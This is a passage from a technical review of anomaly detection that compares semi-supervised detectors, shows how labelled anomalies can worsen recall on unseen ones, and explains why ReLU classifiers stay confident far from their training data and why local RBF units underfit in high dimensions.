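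$$y_j\big(\lVert\phi(x_j)-c\rVert^2 - R^2\big) \le -\gamma + \xi^*_j$$

The $R^2$ term penalises a large ball even where there are no labelled anomalies, and the two-class objective has no such term. In the one-dimensional example, a ball without a kernel is an interval. An interval fitted around the normal data would reject −6, and the labelled anomalies near 4 would affect only where the interval ends.

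Görnitz and colleagues tested the argument on artificial two-dimensional data in which the normal points formed two round clusters. When the training and test data had the same kinds of anomaly, methods derived from two-class classifiers clearly beat SVDD, which uses no labels. The researchers then removed two of the three anomaly clusters from the training data but kept them in the test data. They measured the area under the ROC curve only for false alarm rates up to 1% and averaged it over 25 repetitions.

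With the two new clusters in the test, an ordinary SVM and a semi-supervised classifier both scored below SVDD, however much of the training data was labeled. SVDD scored only about 40%. SSAD scored best, and came close to its highest score with just 15% of the data labeled. The comparison is clean because the only change was which anomalies the training data contained. But the researchers chose where to put the clusters, and the density argument implies that the SVM would have done much better on a new cluster on the far side of the seen anomalies.

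Their second experiment used about 145,000 web connections from a research institute and 27 classes of attack generated with an attack toolkit. They trained on 966 normal connections and 34 attacks, and no attack class appeared in both the training and test data. All three methods detected the plain attacks about equally well. The researchers then disguised the attacks by adding common web headers, and SVDD's score fell to 70%. Forcing labelled anomalies outside the SVDD ball, without using the labelled normal data, added about five percentage points. With 15% of the data labelled, SSAD separated the disguised attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly.

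This shows that labels can greatly improve a model of normal data. It does not show that two-class classifiers miss real attacks, because the network experiment didn't include any two-class classifiers. The test attacks may also have closely resembled the training attacks. Fifteen of the 27 classes were buffer overflows, which write more data than a program has room for, so almost any split would put buffer overflows in both the training and test sets.

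A simpler way to combine the two approaches is to run a one-class detector first and pass only the inputs it recognises to a two-class classifier. This would work in the one-dimensional example, because the detector would reject −6 before it reached the classifier. Lau, Zhou and colleagues tried nine such combinations on their datasets and found that they consistently performed no better than random. The density argument does not explain such a complete failure. The same researchers also suggest, but do not test, estimating the density level set as accurately as possible while keeping the error on seen anomalies below a fixed limit, which is closer to the formulation of Görnitz and colleagues.

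### When labelled anomalies make a detector worse

Starting from a model of normal data does not entirely remove the problem. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared neural detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one kind of labelled anomaly. They set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of normal data, then measured its recall separately on each kind of anomaly. They define relative scoring bias as the difference in recall between two detectors, here the one trained with labelled anomalies minus the one trained without them. A negative value means the labels made the detector worse at catching that kind of anomaly.

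One of their datasets was Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey-scale pictures of ten types of clothing and accessories. Tops were the normal class. Deep SVDD, the detector without labels, trains a network to map normal data close to a centre. Deep SAD, the version with labels, also pushes labelled anomalies away from that centre. Both trained on 6,000 tops. When the labelled anomalies were all of one kind, Deep SAD also received 600 of them. The table gives average recall over 100 runs.

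| Test class | Tops only | Tops and shirts | Tops and sneakers | Tops and an equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 (seen) | 0.11 | 0.69 (seen) |
| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Coat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Dress | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Bag | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trouser | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
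| Sandal | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 (seen) | 1.00 (seen) |

Training on shirts made the detector much better at recognising pullovers and coats, but it missed most of the boots it had previously caught. Average recall across the eight unseen classes rose only from 0.38 to 0.40, so a pooled score would have hidden both changes. Training on sneakers was safer because it greatly improved recall on sandals and bags and left the other classes almost unchanged. Mixing shirts and sneakers restored recall on boots but not on trousers, where it fell to 0.05.

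The same thing happened with recordings of mobile radio signals, where the anomalies were unauthorised transmissions. Training on one narrowband attack raised Deep SAD's recall on another narrowband attack from 0.02 to 0.93, but recall on the two wideband attacks fell from 0.99 without labels to 0.38 and 0.50. Training on a wideband attack instead caused no comparable drop, but recall on both narrowband attacks remained below 0.1.

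Ye and colleagues concluded that labelled anomalies are most likely to do harm when they resemble normal data. They suggest that such examples force large changes in the scoring function, which affect other anomalies unevenly. To tell tops from shirts, for instance, the network may have to emphasise small differences between similar garments and rely less on features that used to identify boots as anomalies.

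Even a moderate change in the scores of unseen anomalies can greatly change the share detected at a fixed false alarm rate. Suppose the anomaly scores of normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. If unseen anomalies have a mean score of 3 and the same spread, the detector catches 91% of them. If training on labelled anomalies lowers that mean to 1, the detector catches only 26%.

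The size of the loss also depends on the detector. Ye and colleagues tested autoencoders too. These networks learn to reproduce their input, and a poor reproduction suggests an anomaly. Adding labelled shirts lowered an autoencoder's recall on boots only from 0.98 to 0.90, but its recall on trousers fell from 0.59 to 0.07.

These experiments cast doubt on the claim that a method is safe once it starts from normal data. Deep SAD is built around a model of normal data, much as Görnitz and colleagues recommended, and it still became far worse at detecting some unseen anomalies. The experiments do not test the density-ratio argument directly, because none of them used an ordinary two-class classifier.

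A developer cannot easily tell in advance whether this will happen. The paper proves that a finite sample is enough to estimate the relative scoring bias, but the proof assumes a representative sample of the anomalies in question, which doesn't exist for unseen anomalies.

### When a two-class classifier does generalise

However, unseen anomalies often share features with seen ones, so a classifier that has learned to reject some may reject others too. The jump in recall on pullovers and coats supports this, as does the score of 0.543 on remote access, an attack absent from the network's training data.

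The strongest version of the reply assumes that future anomalies come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (Le, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2023) builds its methods on this assumption. It models normal data with one density and all anomalies with another, whether they are labelled or hidden among the unlabelled data. The risk to minimise is the average loss on each class, weighted by how common that class is. A new anomaly is then another test example from a known class, and ordinary learning theory applies.

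The assumption can be weaker than that. Let $u(x)$ be the density of the unseen anomalies. The share of them that the best two-class classifier accepts is

$$\int_{\{x\,:\;p(x)/q(x)>\rho\}} u(x)\,dx$$

The classifier generalises when this number is small, that is, when nearly all unseen anomalies fall where seen anomalies are at least as common as normal data, after allowing for how common each class is overall.

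The classifier accepts or rejects an unseen anomaly according to which side of the boundary it falls on, not how close it is to the seen anomalies. In the one-dimensional example, a new cluster around 10 is farther from the seen anomalies at 4 than the normal data are, but the classifier rejects it with odds of $e^{32}$ to 1. It accepts a cluster around −6 with the same odds.

A stricter condition gives a guarantee for any classifier. Suppose there is a constant $K$ such that $u(x) \le K q(x)$ everywhere. Integrating both sides over the accepted region gives

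$$\text{share of unseen anomalies accepted} \;\le\; K \times \text{share of seen anomalies accepted}$$

If $K$ is 5 and the classifier misses 1% of the seen anomalies, it misses at most 5% of the unseen ones. The model used by Le and colleagues corresponds to $K=1$. But no such $K$ exists if some unseen anomalies lie where the seen anomalies have zero density, as may well happen with an entirely new kind of attack.

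The same conditions apply when a classifier's only input is features produced by another network. Then $p$, $q$ and $u$ are densities of those features, and two defects that look quite different in a photograph may fall on the same side of the boundary. This could be why the ordinary network that Lau, Zhou and colleagues trained on DINOv2 features of bottles scored 0.996 on unseen defects, against 0.683 for a random ranking, though they did not test that explanation.

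Checking either condition requires knowledge of $u$, which the developer does not have. Similarity to the seen anomaly can be a misleading substitute for that knowledge. Ye and colleagues measured the distance between classes in the pictures and found that dresses and bags were equally far from shirts. After training with shirts as the seen anomaly, recall rose from 0.17 to 0.24 on dresses but fell from 0.49 to 0.38 on bags.

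## Why neural classifiers stay confident far from their training data

Far from the training data, a network's output depends on the kind of function it computes and on how training shaped that function closer to the data. Researchers had long noticed that networks are often confident about inputs unlike anything in training. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this is almost unavoidable for ReLU networks if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

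### Following a ray away from the data

A neural classifier usually computes one score $f_k(x)$ per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{f_k(x)} / \sum_r e^{f_r(x)}$. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. If $g$ is the score for "normal" minus the score for "anomalous", the probability of "normal" is $1/(1+e^{-g})$.

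A ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes on its weighted sum. Once we fix which units are active, every layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so the network reduces to $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ has one row per class. The inputs that share a pattern of active units form a region with flat sides. This region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ such regions, so the number of regions is finite.

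Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves along a ray from the origin. Once the ray has left a region it cannot return, because a convex region would also have to contain the stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the scores of classes 1 and 2 is

$$f_1(\alpha x) - f_2(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + (a_1 - a_2)$$

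where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the rows of $V$ for the two classes. Unless $(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x$ is exactly zero, the gap grows without bound and the confidence approaches 1. In the simplest case the gap equals $\alpha$. The confidence is then 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Identical rows would keep the gap between those two classes' scores constant throughout the region, which Hein and colleagues find hard to imagine in a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, with exceptions where the leading classes tie. It covers convolutional and residual networks as well as max pooling, but not networks with bounded activations, because their scores cannot grow without limit.

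Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides all scores by a constant $T$. With $T = 10$, the confidence in the simple case still reaches 0.99995, but at $\alpha = 100$ instead of $\alpha = 10$. Rejecting inputs with low confidence does not help either, because the confidence on inputs far from the training data is high.

### Which class wins

The theorem does not determine which class the network will be confident in. For example, two ReLU units can compute $1 - |x|$, which is positive only between −1 and 1. If a detector's "normal" score minus its "anomaly" score equals this function, it rejects everything outside that range with confidence that grows with distance, as its operator wants. Growing confidence is dangerous along rays where the "normal" score is the higher one, because the detector then accepts anomalies.

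Such rays can arise even where the best two-class classifier would reject. Take the earlier example with normal data centred at 0 and seen anomalies centred at 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The log density ratio is

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = -\tfrac{3}{8}x^2 - x + 2.69$$

and it is negative below about −4.3. A ReLU network can only approximate this curve with straight pieces. Suppose its last bend is at −2, near the edge of the normal data, and that it continues from there along the tangent. To the left of −2 the score then falls by only 0.5 per unit. At −6 it is still 1.19, so the network accepts the input with 77% confidence, although the true odds are more than 100 to 1 against. The two-class objective is not to blame here, since its ideal solution rejects −6. The error comes from extending a straight line beyond the data.

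Trained networks do seem to behave this way. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) showed that the predictions of ReLU networks with far more parameters than they need, trained by gradient descent, converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin. Many newer networks use smooth activations instead, which neither proof covers. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that the result carries over. They tested a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, and its output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows almost linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

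### How far is far?

Hein and colleagues measured how much an input must be scaled up before a network becomes overconfident. They trained image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They then multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

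Scaled noise is usually no longer a valid image, because pixel values have a maximum. The theorem doesn't guarantee overconfidence when the range of inputs is limited in this way. But when the researchers moved the scaled images back into the valid range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

They proposed two training methods. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) adds noise images to the training set and penalises high confidence in any class on them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) goes further by searching the neighbourhood of each noise image $Z$ for the version $u$ on which the network is most confident, and applying the penalty there:

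$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{CE}\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_k\ \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the $N$ training images, and $p_k(u)$ is the probability of class $k$. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the search may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average confidence of the three networks trained on CIFAR-10, for which the lowest possible confidence is 0.1.

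| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

ACET greatly lowered confidence on noise and house numbers without worsening the fit. The test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.44%, against 8.87% for the ordinary network. ACET made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data. The theorem also still applied, since some scaling factor always brought the confidence back to 99.9%. That factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

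An input can become large in practice when one of its numbers has no upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the ReLU result to models that forecast a patient's condition, with time as an input. On synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting distribution only a few years beyond the time points the model had for the patient.

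### Drifting towards a constant

Some evidence seems to contradict this. In Hein and colleagues' results, the ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of 0.991 on digits but only 0.463 on noise. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this is a general pattern. They found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often move towards a constant close to the best prediction it could make without using the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

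The experiments covered eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred photographs, sketches, and reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews. Unfamiliarity was measured by how easily a simple classifier could learn to tell the new data from the training data. The more unfamiliar the data, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. Networks that predicted a variance along with a mean gave larger variances on unfamiliar inputs, as the constant would require. This is evidence against the explanation that networks just produce smaller numbers on such inputs.

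Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the network's internal features. The weight matrices in later layers respond mainly to a few directions that matter for the training data. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the fixed bias terms determine most of the output. The researchers supported this explanation with a theoretical analysis of simplified ReLU networks on inputs with a norm (length) of at most 1.

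The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers altered digits to mislead a network, the features grew larger and the outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to face photographs given to a network that estimates age. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, so they suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

### Both effects in one formula

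The two findings fit together once we separate the norm of the input from the norm of the features. Consider a detector of ReLU units whose only bias term, $b$, is in the last layer. Doubling the input then doubles all of its features, so the gap in favour of "normal" is

$$g(x) = b + \lVert x\rVert\, s\!\left(\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

where $s$ depends only on the direction of the input. Kang and colleagues found, in effect, that $s$ tends to be small in unfamiliar directions, which leaves $b$. Hein and colleagues showed that $\lVert x\rVert$ eventually outweighs $b$ however small $s$ may be, unless it is zero.

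Suppose 90% of the training data is normal and $b = \log 9$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. In two unfamiliar directions, $s$ is 0.01 and −0.01. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so if each is between 0 and 1, its norm can't exceed about 55.

| Norm of the input | Probability of "normal", $s = 0.01$ | Probability of "normal", $s = -0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 55 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
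| 1,000 | 0.999995 | 0.0004 |

Within the range of valid images the output stays fairly close to the constant, while at a norm of 1,000 the classifier is almost certain one way or the other. A valid image can still cause high confidence if its direction activates the learned features, as with the deliberately altered noise, because $s$ is then large and the image needs no extreme scaling. The formula is a simplified model, since real networks have biases in other layers too.

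### When the constant means "normal"

An anomaly detector is not necessarily safe when its output drifts towards the constant. If 90% of the training data is normal, the constant is a 0.90 probability of "normal". If only one in a thousand training examples is an anomaly, it is 0.999. In both cases, a detector with the obvious cut-off of 0.5 accepts every input that is unfamiliar enough.

The detector may still rank unfamiliar inputs as more suspicious than normal data, but the operator then has to know to raise the cut-off.

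Another option is to change the constant. Kang and colleagues did this for image classifiers that could abstain, by training a network to predict the reward for each possible answer. The reward was 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, a class guessed without looking at the image is right one time in ten and earns −3.5 on average, so predicting the constant leads the network to abstain. As images became less familiar, this network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. Both did about equally well on familiar images.

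The same calculation works for a detector. Suppose the reward is 1 for accepting a normal input and $-c$ for accepting an anomaly. With 90% normal data, the average reward for accepting is $0.9 - 0.1c$. This average is negative when $c$ is above 9, so a network whose output drifts towards the constant would reject. Inputs for which the output does not drift this way, such as the speckled faces, would remain a problem.

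### Anomalies that the features leave out

An anomaly can also lie close to the normal data and differ only in a feature the network ignores. A network trained to detect denial-of-service attacks may need little more than the connection rate. If its weights on the number of failed logins are zero, an intruder who guesses passwords at an ordinary connection rate gets the same score as a legitimate user. More generally, if $W$ is the weight matrix of the first layer and $Wv = 0$, that layer gives the same output for $x$ and $x + v$, so no later layer can recover the difference and no cut-off on the final score can separate them.

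Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argued that detectors built on the scores of image classifiers respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A blurred or meaningless picture activates few learned features, so it gets a low score and the detector rejects it. The hypothesis is consistent with the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues measured. It also predicts that a detector relying on this shrinkage can miss an unknown object photographed next to a familiar one, because the familiar features are all present.

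*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) draws the same conclusion for anomaly detectors that use features from a pretrained network. These detectors consistently miss anomalies that the features do not capture. The detectors that Lau, Zhou and colleagues trained on MVTec could fail in the same way, because no classifier trained on DINOv2 features can detect a scratch that leaves those features unchanged.

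Novel objects can also share most of their features with known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls classifiers' tendency to confidently mistake new categories for similar known ones the "familiarity trap". This may be why penalising confidence on noise did not help the CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 photographs. Detecting such anomalies requires better features, whereas overconfidence far from the training data comes from how the network turns features into probabilities.

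### A Bayesian last layer

Ordinary training picks a single value for each weight, even where the data would allow many others. A Bayesian treatment keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions over it. Doing this for a whole network takes a lot of computation, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that doing it for the last layer alone is enough to keep confidence below 1 far from the data.

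The method starts from a trained network and leaves its weights as they are. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that enter the last layer and $\mu$ the trained weights of that layer, so that the score gap is $\mu\cdot\phi(x)$. The Laplace approximation replaces the single vector $\mu$ with a bell-shaped distribution centred on it. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ comes from the curvature of the training loss, including a term for the prior, which describes how large the weights are likely to be before any data. Where the data pin a weight down, the loss curves steeply and the variance is small. The gap for input $x$ then has mean $\mu\cdot\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, and the averaged probability is approximately $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with

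$$z(x) = \frac{\mu\cdot\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}}$$

Far along a ray the features grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The numerator and the square root then both grow at the same rate, so $z$ levels off instead of growing without bound. In the limit, its absolute value cannot exceed

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. In the simple two-class case, where the gap equals $\alpha$, the network has one feature with a weight of 1. Its confidence depends on the standard deviation of that weight as follows.

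| $\alpha$ | Fixed weight | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.630 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.83 | 0.630 |

This guarantee is limited. The ceiling is below 1 but can be well above one half. $z$ also always has the same sign as the original gap, so at a cut-off of 0.5 the detector accepts exactly the same inputs as before. Kristiadi and colleagues present this as an advantage because it preserves the original classifier's accuracy. For anomaly detection, however, the repair helps only if the operator also raises the cut-off.

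Raising the cut-off helps only if the weights are more uncertain in unfamiliar directions. In the table, confidence still rises with distance, so a cut-off that rejects distant inputs would also reject closer ones. Suppose instead that there are two features, each with a weight of 1. Normal inputs have a value of 5 on a feature whose weight has a variance of 0.01, and a strange input has a value of 500 on a feature whose weight has a variance of 4. The original network is more than 99% confident that both are normal. After the repair, its confidence is still 99% for the normal inputs but falls to 69% for the strange one, so a cut-off of 0.9 would separate them.

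The method often worked well in experiments, but not always. Kristiadi and colleagues first trained networks to separate two easily confused classes and tested them on noise images multiplied by 100. With two classes from CIFAR-10, the method lowered average confidence on the noise from 98.9% to 50.6% and raised the AUROC for telling noise from real images from 0.11 to 0.995. It also lowered confidence on the real images, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

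They then tried networks with more classes, to which their theorem doesn't apply, on noise multiplied by 2,000. On CIFAR-10 the repaired network separated noise from photographs perfectly. On MNIST it remained 99.9% confident on the noise, with an AUROC of only 0.096. An approximation covering all layers raised the AUROC to 0.973, but it took 151 seconds to make predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version.

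The outcome also depends on the variance of the prior. A larger variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also on ordinary inputs. The researchers chose the variance by balancing the fit to validation data against uncertainty on uniform noise, so the tuning data resembled the scaled noise used in the test. The gain was much smaller on real images of an unfamiliar kind. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964. The method uses only $\phi(x)$, so it can't detect anomalies that leave the features unchanged.

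### Other ways to measure uncertainty

Developers often train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This can fail too, because the networks may extrapolate in similar ways. In an experiment by Rocha and colleagues, such ensembles gave confident wrong answers far from the training data.

Another approach changes how the detector uses its features. Jang and Kim (2020) pointed out in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* that an ordinary last layer accepts a half-space of the feature space. Much of that half-space may contain no normal data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model for predicting the responses of single cells, instead estimates the density of the training data in feature space. It relies on an earlier theorem that this density approaches zero along almost every ray from the origin. The theorem assumes that the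 rows of the matrix from inputs to features are linearly independent in every region. This assumption fails if any feature stays constant in some region, and it always fails when there are more features than inputs.

Output layers that score inputs by their distance from fixed points also avoid accepting a half-space, but accepting only a bounded region does not ensure good detection. Sharma and Mourya (2026) proved in *Beyond the Simplex* that one such score accepts only a bounded region of feature space. In their experiments, however, it typically did worse than nearest-neighbour methods and scores taken from an ordinary last layer.

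## Why highly local classifiers underfit in high dimensions

A unit that responds only near a chosen point outputs nearly zero far from the data, so it avoids the confident mistakes that classifiers based on half-spaces make there. But when each input has hundreds of numbers, even normal data can lie far from any chosen point, and a classifier built from these units may fail to fit its training examples.

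### A unit that responds in a ball

The standard local unit is the Gaussian RBF unit. It has a centre $c$ and a width $s$, and its output for an input $x$ is

$$h(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-c\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

This is the Gaussian kernel of the one-class SVM with one of the two inputs fixed at $c$. The output is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction. If a detector accepts inputs whose output exceeds 0.5, it accepts a ball with a radius of about 1.18 widths. At ten widths from the centre the output is $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, so the detector rejects any input that far away.

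A network of several units doesn't always behave this way. It adds up the outputs with weights $w_i$ and a bias $b$:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i h_i(x)$$

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) point out in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* that every $h_i$ vanishes far from all the centres. The score then becomes $b$, so the network rejects distant inputs only if $b$ is on the "anomalous" side of the threshold. They also cite Keerthi and Lin's result that an SVM with a Gaussian kernel assigns the whole space to the larger class if the penalty for training errors stays fixed while the kernel width shrinks to zero or grows without limit. In anomaly detection the larger class is usually the normal one, so such an SVM would accept everything.

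### The same unit in 1,024 dimensions

Suppose each normal input consists of $d$ independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and the unit is centred at their mean, 0. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of $d$ squares, with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. The table shows the output of a unit of width 1 at the typical squared distance $d$, and the mean and standard deviation of the output of a unit whose width grows with the dimension.

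| Numbers per input | Output with $s=1$ | Output with $s^2=d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.67 ± 0.24 |
| 21 (as in Thyroid) | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.61 ± 0.09 |
| 119 (as in NSL-KDD) | $10^{-26}$ | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| 1,024 (as in MVTec) | $10^{-222}$ | 0.61 ± 0.01 |

With 1,024 numbers per input, the unit of width 1 outputs almost zero for the inputs it should accept. Neural networks often compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, whose smallest positive value is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds this output to zero.

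The wide unit instead gives nearly every normal input the same score, and no other width does much better. If $a = d/2s^2$, the typical output is $e^{-a}$, with a standard deviation of roughly $a e^{-a}\sqrt{2/d}$. The standard deviation is largest when $a=1$, where it is only 0.016 in 1,024 dimensions.

Giving all normal inputs equal scores works well for a detector when anomalies score differently, but only some anomalies do. If an anomaly has twice the usual spread in every number, the wide unit's output falls from 0.607 to about 0.14. If it instead differs by four standard deviations in a single number, its average squared distance rises only from 1,024 to 1,040, and the output falls only to 0.602, well within the normal variation.

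Real data often has far fewer effective dimensions than it has numbers. In NSL-KDD, for instance, only one of a categorical feature's columns is 1 for any connection. If the data vary with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along independent directions, the mean squared distance is $\sum\lambda_i$ and its variance, for bell-shaped data, is $2\sum\lambda_i^2$. The relative spread is then $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

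$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension equals $d$ when all variances are equal. But if ten directions have a variance of 1 and the other 1,014 have a variance of 0.001, it is about 12, and a unit of suitable width scores normal inputs at roughly 0.61 ± 0.12. How hard it is to fit such a unit therefore depends on the data, and the number of input dimensions can greatly overstate the difficulty.

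### Few units that cannot fit the training data

To fit a unit, gradient descent moves its centre in the direction that most changes the output:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial c} = h(x)\,\frac{x-c}{s^2}$$

The output $h(x)$ is a factor in this gradient, so the gradient vanishes when the output does. With 1,024 dimensions and $s=1$, typical training examples do not measurably move the centre. A network of a few such units then outputs its bias for almost every example, and further training can change little besides that bias. With $s^2 = 1{,}024$, the gradient is usable but small. Moving the centre by one standard deviation in the best direction changes the output for a typical input by about 0.02. The next layer would need very large weights to turn these differences into a clear decision.

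In either case the training loss stays high, which is underfitting. Developers can reduce the problem by initialising the centres at training examples and setting the widths from typical distances. This calculation may explain why local units had high training error on MVTec, though the way the researchers initialised them could also have contributed.

Lau, Seck and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues for the claim that local units are more reliable than global units on adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network, but harder to train. The reliability makes sense, since an alteration that moves an input away from every centre lowers the output of every local unit, and with it the network's confidence. They also cite Hartman and Keeler (1991), who found that local units can converge faster. In that account, the advantage of global units is that they need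 exponentially fewer neurons in high dimensions. So RBF units are not hard to train in every setting.

The choice of loss matters as well. Suppose the output of a single unit is the network's final answer, read as the probability of "normal", and the loss for a normal example is $-\log h(x)$. This equals

$$\frac{\lVert x-c\rVert^2}{2s^2}$$

and its gradient grows with distance instead of vanishing, provided the computer works with the logarithm directly. A normal example 32 units from the centre would then pull on it strongly even with $s=1$. The same trick doesn't help a unit in a hidden layer, because its output passes through further weights before it reaches the loss, and the factor $h(x)$ remains.

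*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaces SVMs that use RBF kernels with small RBF networks in detectors of adversarial images, and reports comparable performance with far fewer centres. An SVM places its centres on training examples, usually with one width for all of them, and the number of centres depends on the data and may be large. In an RBF network, the developer chooses the number of units, and training adjusts each unit's centre and width together with the weights. The detectors used features from inside a trained image classifier, not raw pixels, so the result doesn't show that a few units could fit any high-dimensional data.

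### Many units that fit but do not generalise

A kernel machine with a centre on every training example doesn't have this difficulty. The matrix of similarities between the examples is invertible whenever the examples are all different, so for any labels, some set of weights reproduces them exactly. In 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance between two random normal inputs is around 2,048. With $s=1$, their similarity is about $e^{-1024}$, so each centre affects only its own example. Such a machine can classify every training example correctly, with a low training loss, but generalise poorly because it gives every new input the same score, $b$.

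Bengio and colleagues study this second failure. They write the kernel as $\exp(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$, so their $\sigma^2$ corresponds to $2s^2$. Their first exact result limits how often a straight line can cross the boundary between the classes. Along a line, each multidimensional Gaussian is a constant times a one-dimensional Gaussian. By an earlier theorem, a weighted sum of $k$ such Gaussians with equal widths, plus a bias, can change sign at most $2k$ times. If some line crosses the boundary $m$ times without lying in it, the classifier therefore needs at least $\lceil m/2\rceil$ Gaussians. A wavy boundary that a line crosses 19 times needs at least ten, even though a sine function describes it with a few parameters.

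The bound applies to reproducing the boundary exactly. Bengio and colleagues note that if most data lie far from the waves, a straight line through the middle could be good enough, and two Gaussians can produce that line.

Their second result concerns parity, the function that indicates whether a string of $d$ bits contains an even number of ones. A weighted sum of Gaussians of one width, centred on the strings, needs at least $2^{d-1}$ non-zero weights to classify every string correctly, even with a bias. For 15 bits, that is 16,384. If the centres can lie anywhere, $d+1$ Gaussians are enough, or 16 for 15 bits. They are evenly spaced along the diagonal from the all-zeros string to the all-ones string, and their weights alternate in sign. The exponential number of Gaussians therefore comes from restricting the centres to the data as well as from using local units.

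In one experiment, researchers trained an SVM to predict the parity of 15-bit strings from too few examples, 4,000 of the 32,768 possible strings. It performed as well as possible on those but was wrong on 90% of 20,000 test strings it hadn't seen. Changing one bit changes the parity, so a string's closest neighbours have the opposite label. Nearly 90% of the test strings had one of these neighbours in the training set, and with a narrow kernel the SVM mostly copied the nearest label.

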